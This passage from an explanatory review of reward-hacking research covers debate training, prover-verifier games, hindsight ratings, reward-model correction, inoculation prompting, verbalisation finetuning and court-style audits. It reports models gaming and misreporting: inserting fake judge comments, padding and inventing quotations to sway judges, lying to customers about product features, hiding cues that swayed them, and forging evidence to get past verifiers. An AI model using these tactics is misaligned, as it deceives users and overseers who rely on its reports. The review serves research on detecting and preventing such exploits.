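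Without a critic, the generator learned to add fake comments from the judge or a critic to its solutions. About 90% of its solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

With a critic, the judge's verdicts remained reliable for much longer and the generator kept the accuracy it had gained. Its accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. The critic raised the peak by only 2.1 percentage points, but preventing the later decline matters more, because a developer without gold labels wouldn't know when to stop training.

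The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long text. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this. Kenton and colleagues think hacking the judge is "probably the default result" of debate training without such restrictions. However, a word limit may leave the critic too little space to explain a subtle mistake.

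A weaker judge was easier to fool. When the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning at length, the critic invented quotations and put its accusations in bold or capitals. Letting the generator reply to the critic made the judge more reliable. Kenton and colleagues report that in a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, the generator became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

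It was hard for the critic to win by telling the truth. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues rewarded the critic for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, whether the solution was right or wrong, and it improved only slowly. The same model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones when it acted as the judge, so the difficulty was in getting the judge to believe the critic.

Debate also requires a judge who checks what the critic claims. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tried five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. In three pairings, adding a critic reduced the judge's false positive rate by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, and the judge rejected about as many correct answers as before. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising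 wrong answers, and adding it didn't help. Those judges also checked the answers much less often once they had a critic's opinion to rely on.

Trained debaters can therefore exploit an AI judge, at least when nothing limits the critic. Human judges might have similar weaknesses, since conference reviewers gave higher scores to padded reviews. But neither Kenton's nor Elasky's experiments used human judges.

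### Answers written to be easy to check

Developers can also train a model to write answers that a weaker judge can check. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in 2024 with school maths problems. They trained a small verifier to recognise correct solutions, and a larger model to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept. They also trained a "sneaky" version of the larger model to write wrong solutions that would fool the verifier, then trained the verifier on those, and repeated the whole process several times.

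As training went on, people with limited time became better at checking the helpful model's solutions but worse at checking the sneaky model's. The second result shows that an optimiser could still exploit the improved judge. The sneaky model had trained against the small verifier, but its tricks also worked on people. Similarly, Wen and colleagues' models learned to satisfy weak automated graders and then misled human raters.

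Elasky and colleagues point out that the method optimises for how easily a judge can follow the reasoning rather than for whether the conclusion is true. The developers also needed gold labels to decide which solutions were correct, so they couldn't have trained the verifier in the same way on questions where a rater's verdict was the only measure of quality.

Asking for a clearer layout may not help. Kenton and colleagues had their generator, working without a critic, write solutions in numbered steps of limited length. Its accuracy peaked lower than with ordinary solutions and then fell quickly. They suspected that the model was putting effort into the format instead of the mathematics.

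### Ratings given after the consequences

A person who rates advice immediately has to predict whether it will work, and the adviser can influence that prediction. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) therefore proposed collecting ratings after the judge has seen the consequences. They simulated the consequences because waiting for real ones would be slow and sometimes harmful.

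Their main example is a shopping assistant that can see a table of product details hidden from the customer. The training works like this:

1. A simulated customer asks the assistant about three products and decides whether to buy one.
2. The simulation reveals whether the purchase met the customer's requirement.
3. The simulated customer compares two such episodes, knowing how they turned out, and training uses that choice.

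An assistant trained on immediate ratings told a customer that two products had the 8K resolution he wanted, when none did. Under hindsight ratings, the customer finds out before he rates the assistant, so this lie would earn nothing. The assistant can still influence what the customer buys, but it can't make an unsuitable product suitable.

A language model played the customer in training, but Liang and colleagues tested the finished assistants on 200 people. Each person received a requirement and used one of the two assistants. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. The score for buying a suitable product was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when a $400 product would do scored 0.8.

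| Measure | Assistant trained on immediate ratings | Assistant trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score for the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before people learned the outcome, they rated the two assistants nearly the same. A company that collected only immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the more honest assistant.

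Hindsight helps only with consequences the judge sees. In the human study, only buyers learned whether the product met their requirement. An assistant trained on ratings like these might learn to recommend the more expensive of two suitable products. It might also tell a demanding customer that nothing was suitable even when something was, because the customer would never find out.

Some evidence suggests that this doesn't happen quickly. In the simulated shop, the quality of customers' decisions kept improving as the assistant trained on hindsight ratings. But each product had only a price and eight other features, and a language model did the judging. Liang and colleagues didn't train an assistant on real people's hindsight ratings.

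Many consequences are also harder to observe than a television's resolution. If a chatbot persuades a user that she owes her friend no apology, she may never learn what an apology would have achieved. A simulation could show her a plausible outcome, but the accuracy of her rating would then depend on whether the simulation correctly predicted her friend's response.

### Updating the reward model as the policy changes

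The remedies so far change what the judge knows when she gives her verdict. Developers can also correct the reward model that stands in for her. A reward model usually learns from comparisons of answers that the policy wrote before reinforcement learning. As training continues, the policy writes different kinds of answers, and the reward model becomes less accurate on them. New ratings would help but are expensive.

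Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reused the old ratings instead. They periodically retrained the reward model, giving more weight to comparisons between answers that the current policy was likely to write. For answers A and B, the basic weight is

(P_now(A) / P_start(A)) × (P_now(B) / P_start(B))

where P_start and P_now are the probabilities that the starting policy and the current one write that answer. If the current policy is three times as likely to write A and twice as likely to write B, the comparison gets a weight of 6. For long answers these weights can become extreme, so Ackermann and colleagues flattened them heavily, partly by raising them to the power of 0.001. That alone would reduce a weight of 6 to about 1.002.

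On a summarisation task with a small model, summaries beat the reference summary 62.9% of the time after standard training and 73.6% after training with Ackermann and colleagues' method. But they had also changed the divergence penalty to measure distance from the policy at the end of the previous round instead of from the original policy. In a separate comparison with one training run per method, standard training won 59.6% of the time, the new penalty alone 67.5%, and the full method 71.7%. The new penalty accounted for most of the gain in that comparison.

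The "truth" in these experiments was the verdict of a larger reward model or, in one test, of GPT-4.1 nano. The method makes the reward model match the judge's verdicts more closely but does not correct the judge's mistakes.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, started with flawed rewards that people had written by hand. In one simulation, the reward was the average speed of traffic, and self-driving cars learned to block a motorway on-ramp so that nobody could merge. The repair method shows a judge the behaviour that the flawed reward produces next to the behaviour of a reference policy and asks which is better. It then learns a correction from the answers:

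repaired reward = original reward + correction

Where the original reward ranked the two behaviours wrongly, the method mainly lowers the reward for the worse one. It then trains a new policy on the repaired reward and repeats the comparison, so it may find exploits that the last correction missed. On four simulated tasks, the method matched or outperformed every alternative that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried. They generated the judge's preferences from the true reward, so the experiments don't show how the method would perform with judges who share a blind spot.

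They also tested whether longer training would lead to new exploits of the repaired reward. In the traffic simulation and a simulation of pandemic restrictions, policies trained for longer scored as well or better on the true reward. In a simulation of insulin treatment for diabetes, they eventually scored worse. A repaired reward can therefore pass every comparison made during the repair and still fail under further optimisation.

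### Telling the model that the exploit is allowed

Developers sometimes can't fix a grader in time, or don't know what is wrong with it, but they can still try to influence what a model learns from exploiting it. Cheating in training can spread to other situations, as it did with Anthropic's Hacker-Opus, and *inoculation prompting* is meant to prevent this. During training, developers tell the model in the prompt that the exploit is allowed, for example that it may pass the tests by any means. They leave this permission out when they release the model.

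Cheating against instructions may teach a model to disregard what people want, whereas a model with permission to cheat may earn the reward without learning this. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models given such permission during training still learned to cheat on the training tasks but misbehaved much less elsewhere.

With inoculation prompting, the judge still accepts the same bad work, and the model still learns how to produce it. A user who writes "just make the tests pass" might accidentally give the model the same permission to produce bad work that it had in training.

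The method might also fail with a reward-seeking model, which would keep cheating without permission if it believed the grader still rewarded cheating. Researchers could test this with contrastive finetuning, by training one model with the permission and one without, and comparing how much each changes its behaviour when its beliefs about the grader change.

### Training a model to admit what swayed it

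*Verbalisation finetuning* also leaves the judge unchanged, but tries to make exploitation visible. Siegel and Turpin, describing research at the AI company Scale, give the example of a prompt that says a Stanford professor believes the answer is A. In their experiments, the grader rewarded the answer such a cue suggested even when it was wrong, so a model can learn to choose A and argue for it without mentioning the professor.

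The researchers trained models to say when a cue had influenced their reasoning. The models still learned to exploit such cues, but they almost always admitted it, whereas models without this training usually hid it. The result also held for kinds of cue left out of the finetuning.

An admission helps only if somebody reads it and acts on it. A human rater who sees only the final answer would be as easy to mislead as before. Penalising admitted exploits could also teach models to stop admitting them. Suppose a model earns 1 point for each exploit and developers deduct 2 points whenever it admits one. The model would gain 1 point by exploiting silently but lose 1 point overall if it admitted the exploit, so training would favour silence unless developers could catch exploits in some other way. A tougher trial would penalise admitted exploits and check whether the models kept admitting them.

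### Appeals, confessions and audits

Courts also have to reach verdicts without an infallible authority to consult. A speculative 2026 proposal for designing the training of AI agents borrows several court practices, but it includes no experimental test.

One practice is a right of appeal. If a task requires a file that is missing, an agent may be able to earn a reward only by cheating. Under the proposal, it could stop and appeal, as long as it attached evidence that somebody could check, such as a list of the files it had received. Baseball discourages frivolous challenges by taking one away when a player is wrong. The proposal would instead have the agent state the probability p that its appeal will succeed, and then charge it a penalty of

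(p − result)²

where the result is 1 if the appeal succeeds and 0 if it fails. Suppose an appeal has a 30% chance of success. An agent that states 30% pays 0.21 on average, while one that claims 90% pays 0.57, so exaggerating doesn't pay.

After each task, the agent would also report any exploits it had used. It would earn a separate reward for accurate confessions, so admitting an exploit wouldn't directly take away its reward for the task. A verifier with a record of past exploits would examine the work. If the verifier's findings didn't match the confession, a stronger verifier would investigate, and the hardest cases would go to a person.

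An agent that modelled the stronger verifier could still exploit this system. The penalty depends on how well the agent predicts whether an appeal will succeed, not on whether the appeal deserves to. If the verifier accepted forged file lists, the agent could attach one and correctly state a high probability of success. Hart's point that a supreme court can be wrong also applies to the last verifier in the chain.

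The proposal would use random audits to catch exploits that the agent didn't confess and the verifier missed. Suppose auditors examine 2% of such cases and recognise half the exploits in them. The agent then has a 1% chance of getting caught, so the penalty would have to be at least 99 times the gain to make the exploit unprofitable. Auditing more cases would allow a smaller penalty, but no audit rate or penalty would deter an exploit that the auditors couldn't recognise. To test the system, researchers could plant known flaws in some tasks, train an agent under the full set of rules, and count how many of its exploits got past every check.
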